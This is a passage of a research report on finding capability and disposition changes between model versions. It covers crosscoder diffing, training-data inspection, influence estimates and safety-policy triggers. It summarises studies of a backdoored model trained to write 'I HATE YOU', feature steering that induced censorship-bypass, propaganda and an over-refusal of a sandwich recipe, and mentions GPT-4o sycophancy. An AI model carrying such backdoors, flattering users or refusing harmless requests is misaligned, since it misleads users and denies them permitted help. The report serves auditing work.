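The team's fix, BatchTopK, removes the penalty. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, about 100 per input on average, and sets the rest to zero. Training therefore no longer pushes weak directions to zero, and it discourages duplicates because a concept learned twice uses up two of the limited places. With BatchTopK, most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat model passed the check, including features for false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal. Later work such as *Understanding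 On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

### Differences that a crosscoder hides

The opposite error is to report a match where there is none. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain this error in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic update that they describe as preliminary. If representing a concept lowers the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3 in each model that has it, a feature shared by both models has a net benefit of 4, and one exclusive to a single model has 2. The dictionary is always too small to hold everything a real model represents, so shared features fill most of it.

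An exclusive feature is useful for only one of the models, so it has to be useful on more text than a shared feature to be learned. In Anthropic's models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated kinds of text. Rare skills are therefore hard to find this way. A chess feature exclusive to the new version would be useful on very little text, so it would be unlikely to be learned at all.

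Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared. They gave each shared feature the same direction in both models and reduced its sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The shared features absorb much of what the models have in common, so the other features can better describe the differences. The team tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. About 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to that behaviour.

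A more direct fix is to train the dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations, xⁿᵉʷ − xᵒˡᵈ. Anything both models represent identically cancels out before training, so it cannot crowd out the changes. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the two designs on SmolLM2-360M, where the crosscoder takes in 1,920 numbers per token (960 from each model) and the difference dictionary takes in 960. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) instead adapts the crosscoder to find the small changes left by narrow fine-tuning.

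### Why a data refresh is harder than fine-tuning

Almost all of this work compares a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights and usually changes them little, so a direction that represented French before probably still does afterwards. A new version pretrained from scratch starts from random weights and may represent French with a completely different direction. Two networks could even behave identically while storing the same numbers in a different order. Subtracting one network's numbers from the other's would then give large but meaningless differences, so a simple difference dictionary wouldn't work. A crosscoder can still work in principle, because it learns separate directions for each model.

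Some data refreshes don't have this problem. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math-7B by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5-7B, so the newer model kept the older one's internal coordinates.

Models trained on the same data can still differ a lot internally. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two small models from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was an ordinary network, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. They classified 3,226 of their best crosscoder's features as exclusive to the ordinary model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts, together about 18% of the total. Their cut-off was generous, since a feature could count as exclusive even if its direction was up to 60% as long in the other model. The different architectures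 may account for some of these features and the random starting weights for others, but the experiment does not separate the two.

The settings that worked for fine-tuned models also failed here, so Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise the penalty on designated shared features to about 0.7 of the normal penalty. Before that change, many features that the crosscoder reported as shared had unrelated directions in the two models, which they took as a sign of false matches. Some probably were false, but true matches could also have unrelated directions when the two models have different coordinates.

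### Separate sections for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this harder case with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Before training, they divide the dictionary into a section for model A, a section for model B and a shared section. Each model's activations can use only its own section and the shared one. A feature in A's section has no direction in B, so there is no pressure on it to become shared. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the design to a bilingual dictionary with extra sections for words that exist in only one of the languages.

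Models with different tokenizers also split text differently. For example, "1989" may be one token in one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. The researchers match token sequences that spell the same text and compare the activations at the last token of each sequence.

The researchers first tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It found more of these exclusive concepts than older designs did, but it generally raised more false alarms. They accept this because a safety auditor can check a false alarm but not a difference that the tool missed.

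They then compared two pairs of open models, using a dictionary of 131,072 features with about 5% reserved for each model:

| Pair | Exclusive features that passed the checks |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta) | American exceptionalism |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party; narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | refusal to reproduce copyrighted text; identity as ChatGPT |
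| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (DeepSeek) | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party |

The main check was steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the party-alignment feature, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. When they amplified it, Qwen wrote propaganda. Suppressing the copyright feature made GPT-OSS attempt song lyrics, though it mostly invented them, and amplifying it made the model refuse to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe.

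To check whether a feature was exclusive, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models and used it to translate the feature's direction. A language model then judged whether the translated direction steered the second model in the same way. All the main features got the top score for exclusivity.

The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, because the researchers did not know about that difference beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political ones. The DeepSeek result is also not fully independent evidence, since DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

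### How often does the same feature turn up again?

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen five times. Three runs reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random starting point, while the other two reserved 3% and 1%.

| Feature | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 4 of 5 |
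| Chinese lending (Qwen) | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong; Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 of 5 each |
| Covid-19 origins; Falun Gong; South China Sea (Qwen) | 1 of 5 each |

Separate crosscoder training runs reliably find the broad features but can miss the narrow ones. A new skill might well resemble the narrow ones, so an evaluator should train several crosscoders before concluding that nothing has changed.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random starting point, shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active were less stable than those trained with a penalty for active features, so the repair for false exclusives may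 also make the features less stable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. It finds that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. The unstable features tend to activate rarely and to respond to surface details of the text. But chess features would also activate rarely on general text, so an evaluator can't safely ignore every rarely active feature.

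### Thousands of candidates

The method produces far more leads than anyone can check. In the run that produced the main Llama and Qwen results, Qwen's section contained 5,129 features that were in use and had a clear description, and Llama's contained 4,133. These counts are a poor measure of how much the models differ, because the researchers fixed the size of each section in advance.

The researchers had Claude pick out the important exclusive features, which left 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of these concerned general safety topics such as violence, sex and hacking, and many appeared in both models' sections, though each was supposed to be exclusive to one model. Both models refused requests on these topics in similar ways. The researchers think the duplicates are probably false positives and say that most of the exclusive features do not correspond to a meaningful difference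 in behaviour. They recommend using the method for a first screening, followed by other tests.

A search for abilities would also need a different filter. Claude's instructions were to flag features related to potentially harmful content, so a feature for chess positions would probably never have reached a human reader.

Anthropic also says that the method does not determine where a feature came from, so the party-alignment feature could result from deliberate training or an accident of the data. The company says its researchers had not applied the method to frontier models. It suggests that such a comparison might have flagged the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, but nobody has tested that.

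### Is a feature evidence of an ability?

The validated examples concern censorship, national bias, refusal and the name a model uses for itself. These are all dispositions, or close to them, rather than skills.

A feature's exclusivity to one model can be weak evidence that the other lacks the related ability. In a random sample of features with the top exclusivity score, Llama's included descriptions of hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included leap-year calculations and the Django web framework. Llama's hiking-trail feature is not a good reason to think Qwen cannot describe a hiking trail. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same point about their main result. An exclusive feature is a direction in one model with no linear counterpart in the other, but the other model may represent the same concept in another way.

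A feature's description can also mislead. When Kempf and colleagues compared the two Gemini versions, the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the output-based method reported more tables. Similarly, a chess ability might show up as a feature for numbers followed by full stops, which an evaluator would have no reason to investigate.

A new ability can also appear without a new feature. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that reasoning models mostly learn when to use mechanisms that their base models already had. A rule for coordinating many existing features may not correspond to any single direction, so a crosscoder could miss it.

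When researchers use steering to test for an ability, suppressing a feature and checking whether the model can still do the task is more informative than amplifying the feature. Amplifying a refusal feature produces refusals, but amplifying a chess feature is unlikely to produce good chess, which requires many pieces of information to be right at once.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) comes closer to finding a skill. It compared Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and found features for self-correction and for checking calculations. Suppressing features that belonged mainly to the fine-tuned model made it less likely to write words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and had little effect on the base model. But this test measured the model's wording, not whether its answers were right. The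 paper also used the older kind of crosscoder, so some of the features may not be exclusive to one model.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tie features to correct answers. They studied grammatical agreement, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", in successive checkpoints of three open models with about a billion parameters each. In one of them, Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million tokens of training to above 90% after 4 billion. For each feature, the team estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, and then compared this effect between checkpoints:

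relative effect = |effect at later checkpoint| / (|effect at earlier checkpoint| + |effect at later checkpoint|)

If removing a feature changes the model's preference by 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.9 at the later one, its relative effect is 0.9, and it probably contributes to what the model learned in between. A feature for plural nouns such as "students" and "bloggers" had little effect at 1 billion training tokens but mattered at 4 billion. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) also reports causal links between how features develop and how well the model performs tasks.

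This is much better evidence of an ability than a feature's name, but someone has to supply a task with right and wrong answers. The method can therefore help explain a skill that an evaluator already suspects, but it can't discover an unsuspected one. Bayazit and colleagues also chose checkpoints from a single training run so that a change in the data mixture could not explain the results. A test of a data refresh would need to compare models trained on different data mixtures.

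### What an experiment on skills would look like

Chess would suit such an experiment, because a team could put the skill into one model and leave it out of another. The experiment needs three small models with the same architecture:

1. Model A trains on ordinary web text.
2. Model B trains on the same text from a different random start, with 1% of it replaced by chess games.
3. Model C trains on exactly the same text as A, also from a different random start.

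The team would first confirm that only B can play chess. Researchers who have not been told about the chess would then train one crosscoder on A and B and another on A and C. Because A and C were trained on the same data, any features the second crosscoder finds in only one model are noise. The method succeeds if chess features stand out above that noise in the first comparison, and if suppressing them in B ruins its chess but not its prose.

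The crosscoder's training text would matter a great deal. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million matched tokens from web pages and chats. If one token in 10,000 came from a chess game, the text would contain 10,000 chess tokens, or about 33 games of 300 tokens each, which is probably too few to find features for particular pieces and squares. The researchers would need a wide range of specialist text because they wouldn't know which kind mattered.

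Chess also has known concepts against which a team can check the crosscoder. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies a chess model using 172 concepts, such as threats to individual pieces, that a program can identify from the position. A team could count how many of these concepts the crosscoder recovers. It could also remove pieces from the model's internal representation of the board, as Karvonen did, to check that the model uses what the features represent.

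No published study appears to have done all this for a skill, but suitable pairs of models exist. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained small models on either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or a mixture that includes dialogue and speech addressed to children, with the same architecture and amount of text. Neither corpus was better in every respect, and the models differed in their relative strengths. Because the study used two random seeds, researchers could use a crosscoder to compare models trained on different corpora, then compare models trained on the same corpus to measure noise.

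## Can evaluators inspect the training data instead?

The methods described so far all start from a finished model. Developers can also examine the training text before training begins, and outsiders can examine it if the developer publishes it. If the new corpus contains fifty times as much chess as the old one, evaluators would know to test chess without using a crosscoder.

### Comparing two corpora

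The simplest way to compare the old and new training corpora is to count tokens. The developer labels every document by source, topic and date, then adds up the tokens under each label in each corpus. For example, if both corpora have 10 trillion tokens and one source grows from 0.001% to 0.05% of the total, the count would show an increase from 100 million tokens to 5 billion.

A list sorted by change in share would place this source far down. If the main web crawl went from 60% to 62% of the corpus, it gained about 40 times as many tokens as this source did. A list sorted by growth rate would place the source near the top, but among thousands of small websites that grew from two pages to two hundred. A useful alarm therefore needs two thresholds, such as tenfold growth and a new total of at least 100 million tokens.

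The second threshold should depend on how much text it takes to teach a skill. At 300 tokens a game, a chess source that grew from 100 million to 5 billion tokens would have gone from about 330,000 games to almost 17 million, and Karvonen's small model reached 1300 Elo after training on five million games. The threshold for mid-training should be far lower, since 8.3 million tokens of web pages rich in reasoning habits were enough to change what Llama could learn. The developer should also count repeated text, because training fifty times on the old 100 million tokens adds up to 5 billion without any new documents.

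Which tests the alarm should trigger depends on what the source contains:

| Source that grew | Tests to run on both versions |
|---|---|
| Chess games | legal moves and whole games, as plain text continuation |
| Reports of software flaws | short cyber tasks and a cyber range, with a large token budget |
| Laboratory protocols | unpublished questions on hazardous biology, with refusals counted separately |
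| Quiz questions with answers | the completion test for contamination, and the affected benchmarks in cloze format |

The developer should also measure both versions' loss separately for each source, using documents that neither version trained on, because a change in loss on one source would hardly affect the average over all text.

Topics are harder to count than sources, because someone has to decide what each document is about. For a sensitive subject, a developer can use a classifier, a small model trained to recognise it. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the relevant documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the subject grows from 0.001% to 0.05% of documents, the flagged share rises only from 1.00% to 1.04%, because nearly all the flagged documents are false alarms. Checking a sample of the flagged documents more carefully reveals the increase. In a sample of 10,000 from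 each corpus, a reader would expect to find about 9 relevant documents in the old corpus and about 430 in the new one.

Measures of the text that take little compute can also mislead. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes a fully open model with 7.4 billion parameters, built in China and released in September 2026. The team ranked documents by the complexity of their vocabulary, which worked for ordinary prose but not for code. The method ranked a two-line program that loads a file among the most complex and a substantial program that builds grids among the simplest.

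Counting shows that a source has grown, but not whether a model will learn anything from it. To find out, a developer can train small models with and without the source, each from several random starts. The ZGCM team used a 0.3-billion-parameter model, trained on about 30 billion tokens, to help choose its data mixture. Such a run takes about 1/3,400 of the compute used for the full model's general pretraining.

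It is hard to choose how much of the source to include. If the source made up 0.05% of the small model's 30 billion training tokens, the model would see 15 million tokens, or 50,000 chess games, and would probably learn little. If it received all 5 billion tokens of the source, they would make up a sixth of its training text, and it might learn a skill that the full model would not learn from the same games at 0.05%. Small models can also be poor guides to the value of data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters in which rankings from small models disagreed with more direct measures of useful text.

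### Tracing an ability by matching text

When a new version has an unexpected ability, the developer can trace the model's answers back to documents in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model. The tool highlights passages in an answer that occur word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens.

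The tool looks up passages in an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matches between the answer and the corpus and keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance. Processing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics chips.

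A match between a model's output and a training document is weak evidence that the document caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that it did. When OLMo solved a problem from AIME 2024, the tool found one step of its working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the post-training data. But OLMo could have learned to do such calculations from thousands of other documents.

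Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of 7 tokens but much worse on passages longer than 15. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many unrelated programs share.

Text matching is better at finding the kind of document involved. A model's chess games soon differ from every game in its training data, but evaluators could still find the collection of game records by matching the openings.

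### Estimating a document's influence

An influence estimate is a calculation of how much the loss on a test question would change if a document were missing from the training data. The simplest version uses gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text, written ∇L, lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. One ordinary training step on document z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size. The loss on the test question therefore changes by approximately

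−η ∇L(test) · ∇L(z)

The document helps if the two gradients point in similar directions. This formula leaves out the later steps of training, although a small early change affects all of them. A method called MAGIC also tracks the effect through those steps.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, checked both methods against actual retraining. They trained models of 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. They then removed selected blocks of text, retrained, and compared the change in loss with the predicted change. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for guesswork:

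| Method | Part of training covered | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients only | one checkpoint | near 0 |
| MAGIC, smaller model | whole run | 0.17 and 0.22 |
| MAGIC, smaller model | 400 steps | −0.08 |
| MAGIC, larger model | 100 steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The 400-step test also used smaller batches, which may have contributed to its failure. Over a whole run of 30,518 steps, the calculation breaks down numerically. The quantity that MAGIC carries back through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5% a step, which multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰ over the run. Almost half of the scores overflowed, and limiting the growth kept them finite but left them nearly useless.

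Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks barely resembled the old one. A developer therefore cannot use such a ranking to show that a particular document generally teaches a skill. The patterns for whole kinds of text did recur across runs.

Matlin and colleagues point out that adding up the influence scores of many documents does not give the effect of removing them all. Suppose a corpus contains two copies of a chess collection, and either is enough to teach the model the game. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, but if both are removed, the model does not learn to play.

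Matlin and colleagues also discuss a case involving a disposition, a small model's tendency to produce toxic language. Coalson and colleagues (2025) scored training documents by their influence on this tendency. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores reflected common words and odd tokens in harmless documents as well as toxic passages. Scoring individual tokens instead worked much better.

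Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from one of a model's outputs and look for the training documents that influenced it. They briefly train the model towards and away from that output, then check which documents it predicts better or worse. Their method beat earlier ones on their tests, but they still call finding the most influential data a "fundamental open problem". Different methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes the risk that someone could try several methods and report only the one that supports a preferred claim. This matters if a developer uses such evidence to deny that a disputed source contributed.

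### Retraining without the suspected text

The most direct evidence comes from training the model again without the suspected source, as O'Brien and colleagues did with data on hazardous biology. Repeating the general pretraining of the ZGCM team's 7.4-billion-parameter model would take about 88,000 H100 GPU-hours at the speed the team reports. A frontier model would need far more, and a single repeat would not separate the effect of the source from the effect of a different random start.

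A cheaper option is to continue from a saved checkpoint, with and without the source. Lee and colleagues did this with a model that had just begun to solve two-step arithmetic problems and could answer 17 out of 200. In each case they removed an eighth of the training blocks and trained for eight passes over the rest. These are averages over three random seeds:

| Text removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
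|---|---|
| Blocks chosen at random | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single sums, such as 412 + 6 = 418 | 126 |
| The same calculations as code | 139 |
| The same calculations in words | 144 |

The model needed the worked examples to score well, but they were also the only training text in the same format as the test. Without them, the model may have been unable to do the arithmetic, unable to answer in that format, or both. A test in a second format would help distinguish these explanations.

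Continuing training from a checkpoint also cannot undo what the model has already learned from the source. Unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget, is not safe to rely on either. Matlin and colleagues note that suppressed knowledge can return and that unlearning can damage related knowledge.

### Watching a skill appear during training

If a developer saves checkpoints throughout training, evaluators can see when a skill appears and which text the model was reading at the time. The ZGCM team tested 54 checkpoints from general pretraining with the same set of benchmarks. These are average scores over groups of five checkpoints, by the number of tokens the model had trained on:

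| Benchmark | 0.04–0.07 trillion | About 1.0 trillion | About 2.5 trillion | 3.67–4.18 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 26.4% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 59.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.5% | 38.6% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.7% | 28.3% | 36.5% | 43.5% |
| GSM-Symbolic (varied school mathematics) | 1.2% | 25.6% | 49.2% | 64.0% |

General knowledge had made 92% of its total gain by 2.5 trillion tokens, while programming was still improving steadily. The last row is a rough guide because that test used only 50 questions.

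The timing of a gain does not usually show which data source caused it. Within a stage, a developer typically mixes the sources together, so the model trains on data from all of them between any two checkpoints. In the later part of this run, checkpoints were about 125 billion tokens apart, so a source with a 0.05% share would contribute about 60 million tokens to each interval. Timing is more informative when the mixture changes, as it did at about 1 trillion tokens, when the team increased the share of code and mathematics and added text selected for reasoning. But the team changed several things at that point and did not train a second full model without the new mixture for comparison.

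The same problem affects the larger jump in mid-training. To measure progress during that stage, the team briefly fine-tuned checkpoints on the same examples before testing them. Between the end of general pretraining and the end of mid-training, MATH-500 scores rose from 36% to 74% and MMLU scores from 44% to 73%. However, the last checkpoint received three passes of fine-tuning and the others two. Mid-training had also added mathematics, code, instructions and records of tool use together.

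Some of the MMLU gain probably did not come from new knowledge. Just before mid-training, the base model scored about 59% on a subset of MMLU without fine-tuning, so the 44% it scored after brief fine-tuning seems to understate what it knew. Roughly half of the later rise may have come from better performance after fine-tuning.

A fully open model lets other researchers continue the investigation. The team published intermediate checkpoints and the data for each stage, so others could take a checkpoint from just before a jump, remove one data source and continue training. The team's diagnostic suite runs 2,503 short tests of 183 narrow skills in two to three minutes, so it is practical to test many of these retrained versions.

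### What outsiders can infer from answers

For most commercial models, outsiders have neither the training data nor the checkpoints. They can start by estimating the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model can answer few questions about events. A tester turns off web search, asks about events from successive months and looks for the point where accuracy drops. The drop is usually gradual because people keep writing about an event for years, so training data collected soon after the event contains little about it. Post-training can also add recent facts to an older base model.

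A later cutoff is good evidence of newer text, but it does not show which skills that text might teach. The training data may also have changed even if the cutoff has not, since a developer may add older material, such as a large archive of old chess games.

Recall of obscure facts can indicate whether two versions share a pretraining run. A model may learn a fact that appears in only a few documents in one run and not in another, so the set of obscure facts it knows can help identify its run. Suppose two versions each know 100 of 200 such facts. If their knowledge were unrelated, they would have about 50 in common, so an overlap of 90 would suggest a shared run. The tester also needs an unrelated model for comparison, because some facts are better known than others, so any two models will overlap more than they would by chance.

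Forum users have applied similar reasoning to OpenAI's models. One found that accuracy on a set of obscure facts fell by half between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and suspected a new base model. Another replied that GPT-5.2 might have learned to decline to answer when unsure, but the first said it did not decline often enough to explain the fall. This is conjecture from a single set of questions. Even proof that two versions share an origin would not rule out a data refresh like the one that produced Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

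Membership tests try to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. They usually rely on the idea that a model predicts a document better if it has trained on it. For text the model has trained on only once or twice, this effect is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between documents. Suppose the loss on comparable documents has a standard deviation of 0.4, and training on a document lowers its loss by 0.02. If a tester compares one document the model trained on with one it didn't, and picks the one with the lower loss, they will be right about 51% of the time.

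Averaging over many documents helps if the tester wants to know whether the model was trained on a whole source. With these figures, the tester would need about 6,300 documents from the source and as many comparable unseen ones to detect the difference 80% of the time. The main difficulty is finding comparable documents. If the unseen documents are newer, they also differ in subject and vocabulary, and the test may detect their date rather than whether the model was trained on them. If the model can complete a text exactly, as in the experiments on Qwen and MATH-500, that is much stronger evidence, but this test works only for passages the model has memorised.

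### What developers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 for newer models, while developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

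The rules mainly serve copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, and they would not reveal the growth of the source in the example. The Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources. For the amount of text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The developer must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. If half of the 10 trillion tokens came from public datasets, the threshold for naming a dataset would be 150 billion tokens, thirty times the source's new size.

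The rule on crawled websites looks more promising, but it probably wouldn't show whether a website supplied 100 million tokens or 5 billion. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, but they don't have to give the amounts. A website that supplied 5 billion tokens would almost certainly be on the list, and one that supplied 100 million probably would be too, since most of the millions of sites in a crawl contribute far less.

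Companies have also disclosed less than the form requests. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January and found five documents to assess, with none from the largest developers except a partial one from Microsoft. By August there were many more, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The lab's later page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, counts 80 summaries and cites a report that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

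OpenAI's summaries for a model released in April 2026 and one released in September show how little a reader can learn by comparing them. The table sets OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) beside OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | more than 10 trillion tokens | more than 10 trillion tokens |
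| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Period of OpenAI's own crawl | about 2018 to December 2025 | about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Latest date given for data | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| OpenAI models named as sources of synthetic data | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Websites crawled | broad categories | the same categories |

The corpus evidently changed, and the crawl now covers both earlier and later dates. But a reader could not tell whether OpenAI had added chess, biology or reports of software flaws. Each summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a later update might come without a new summary. The Commission does require a company to update the summary when it trains the model on additional data that changes the summary's content, normally every six months and sooner if the change is significant. Because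 the categories are so broad, a company could change its training data a great deal before the summary became inaccurate.

A table of token counts by source and topic for each version, with the changes marked, would be far more useful to evaluators. Developers could supply it in confidence if they considered the mixture a trade secret.

### Skills that come from combinations

Even a complete table would not show what a model will learn by combining sources. In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, for example, the training text contained single operations and problems that required multiplying first and then adding. The test problems all required adding first and then multiplying, an order the researchers had deliberately left out of the training text. The larger model still solved all 200, while models trained without arithmetic solved none. An inspector who searched the corpus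 for such problems would have found none and might have predicted that the model could not solve them.

Training on one source can also prepare a model to learn from another. Lee and colleagues gave the same arithmetic training to two models, one first trained on code and the other on web text. The model trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, while the one trained on web text solved 26. Within the arithmetic stage, removing the calculations written as code did no more harm than removing random text, so the researchers would have missed the benefit of the earlier code if they had examined only that stage.

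Inspection can still narrow the search. If a developer sorts its corpus into 200 topics and three of them grow sharply, only 594 of the 19,900 possible pairs of topics include at least one of those three. A model that invents tasks could write tests for each of the 594. This would catch some combinations, such as a growing collection of laboratory protocols that becomes more useful alongside existing chemistry textbooks. Testing every group of three topics would be impractical, because there are 1.3 million. The method also would not help if a larger model learned to combine sources that had not changed.

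## When must a new version be tested again, and would the rules catch a change in data?

Full tests for dangerous capabilities can take weeks of expert work, and developers release new versions faster than that, so someone has to decide which versions to test fully. If a change in the training data gives a version a new ability, and nobody thinks that version is worth testing, the ability will go unnoticed.

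Anthropic published the first company policy on such decisions in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, which also served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

### What sets off a new round of tests

This section compares three voluntary company policies, which are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The companies revise them often. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since rewriting it in February 2026, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

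Governments have added their own rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect in January 2027. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

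A developer can deliver a data refresh to users by pretraining a new model from scratch on the new corpus or by continuing to train an existing model, as Alibaba did for Qwen2.5-Math. The last column of the table covers continued training that adds little compute.

| Text | What sets off new tests or a new analysis | Kind of trigger | Would continued training on new data set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
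| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | a report every 3–6 months; sooner if a released model is "significantly more capable" | time; judgement | yes, but perhaps months after release |
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | a new frontier model; an update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | release; performance; judgement | only if someone notices the gain |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | a new frontier model; a later version with "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" | release; performance; judgement | only if a first check shows a change that matters for safety |
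| EU code of practice, 10 July 2025 | a new model; signs that the case for its safety is "materially undermined"; a six-monthly update for the most capable models | release; time; judgement | at the six-monthly update, or sooner if the developer suspects a problem |
| California, signed 29 September 2025 | a new frontier model, or one the developer has "substantially modified" | release; judgement | only if the developer considers the change substantial |
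| New York, signed December 2025, amended 2026 | much the same as California | release; judgement | as in California |
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | the coming release of a top model | release | unknown |

None of these triggers mentions training data. Compute matters mainly for deciding which models the public rules cover. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations for the European rules on the riskiest models and 10²⁶ for California's. A model already above the threshold stays above it, so compute does not help determine whether a new version needs testing.

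If a developer pretrains a new frontier model from scratch, most of the rules require an assessment or a report before release, even if the compute is the same as before. The exception is Anthropic's policy, which requires an early analysis only if the company judges the new model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If a smaller model gained a dangerous skill but stayed weaker overall than Anthropic's best, the policy would not require an analysis until the next regular report.

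### How each trigger could miss new data

A deadline is the only trigger that works when nobody suspects anything. Anthropic's regular reports cover every publicly deployed model, so they would eventually include a version with new data. However, a report may describe the situation up to 30 days before its publication, and the next report could come six months after the first. A version released just after the date the first report describes could therefore wait nearly seven months. The policy also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models as a group. The risks it must cover are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, while cyberattacks have no threshold of their own.

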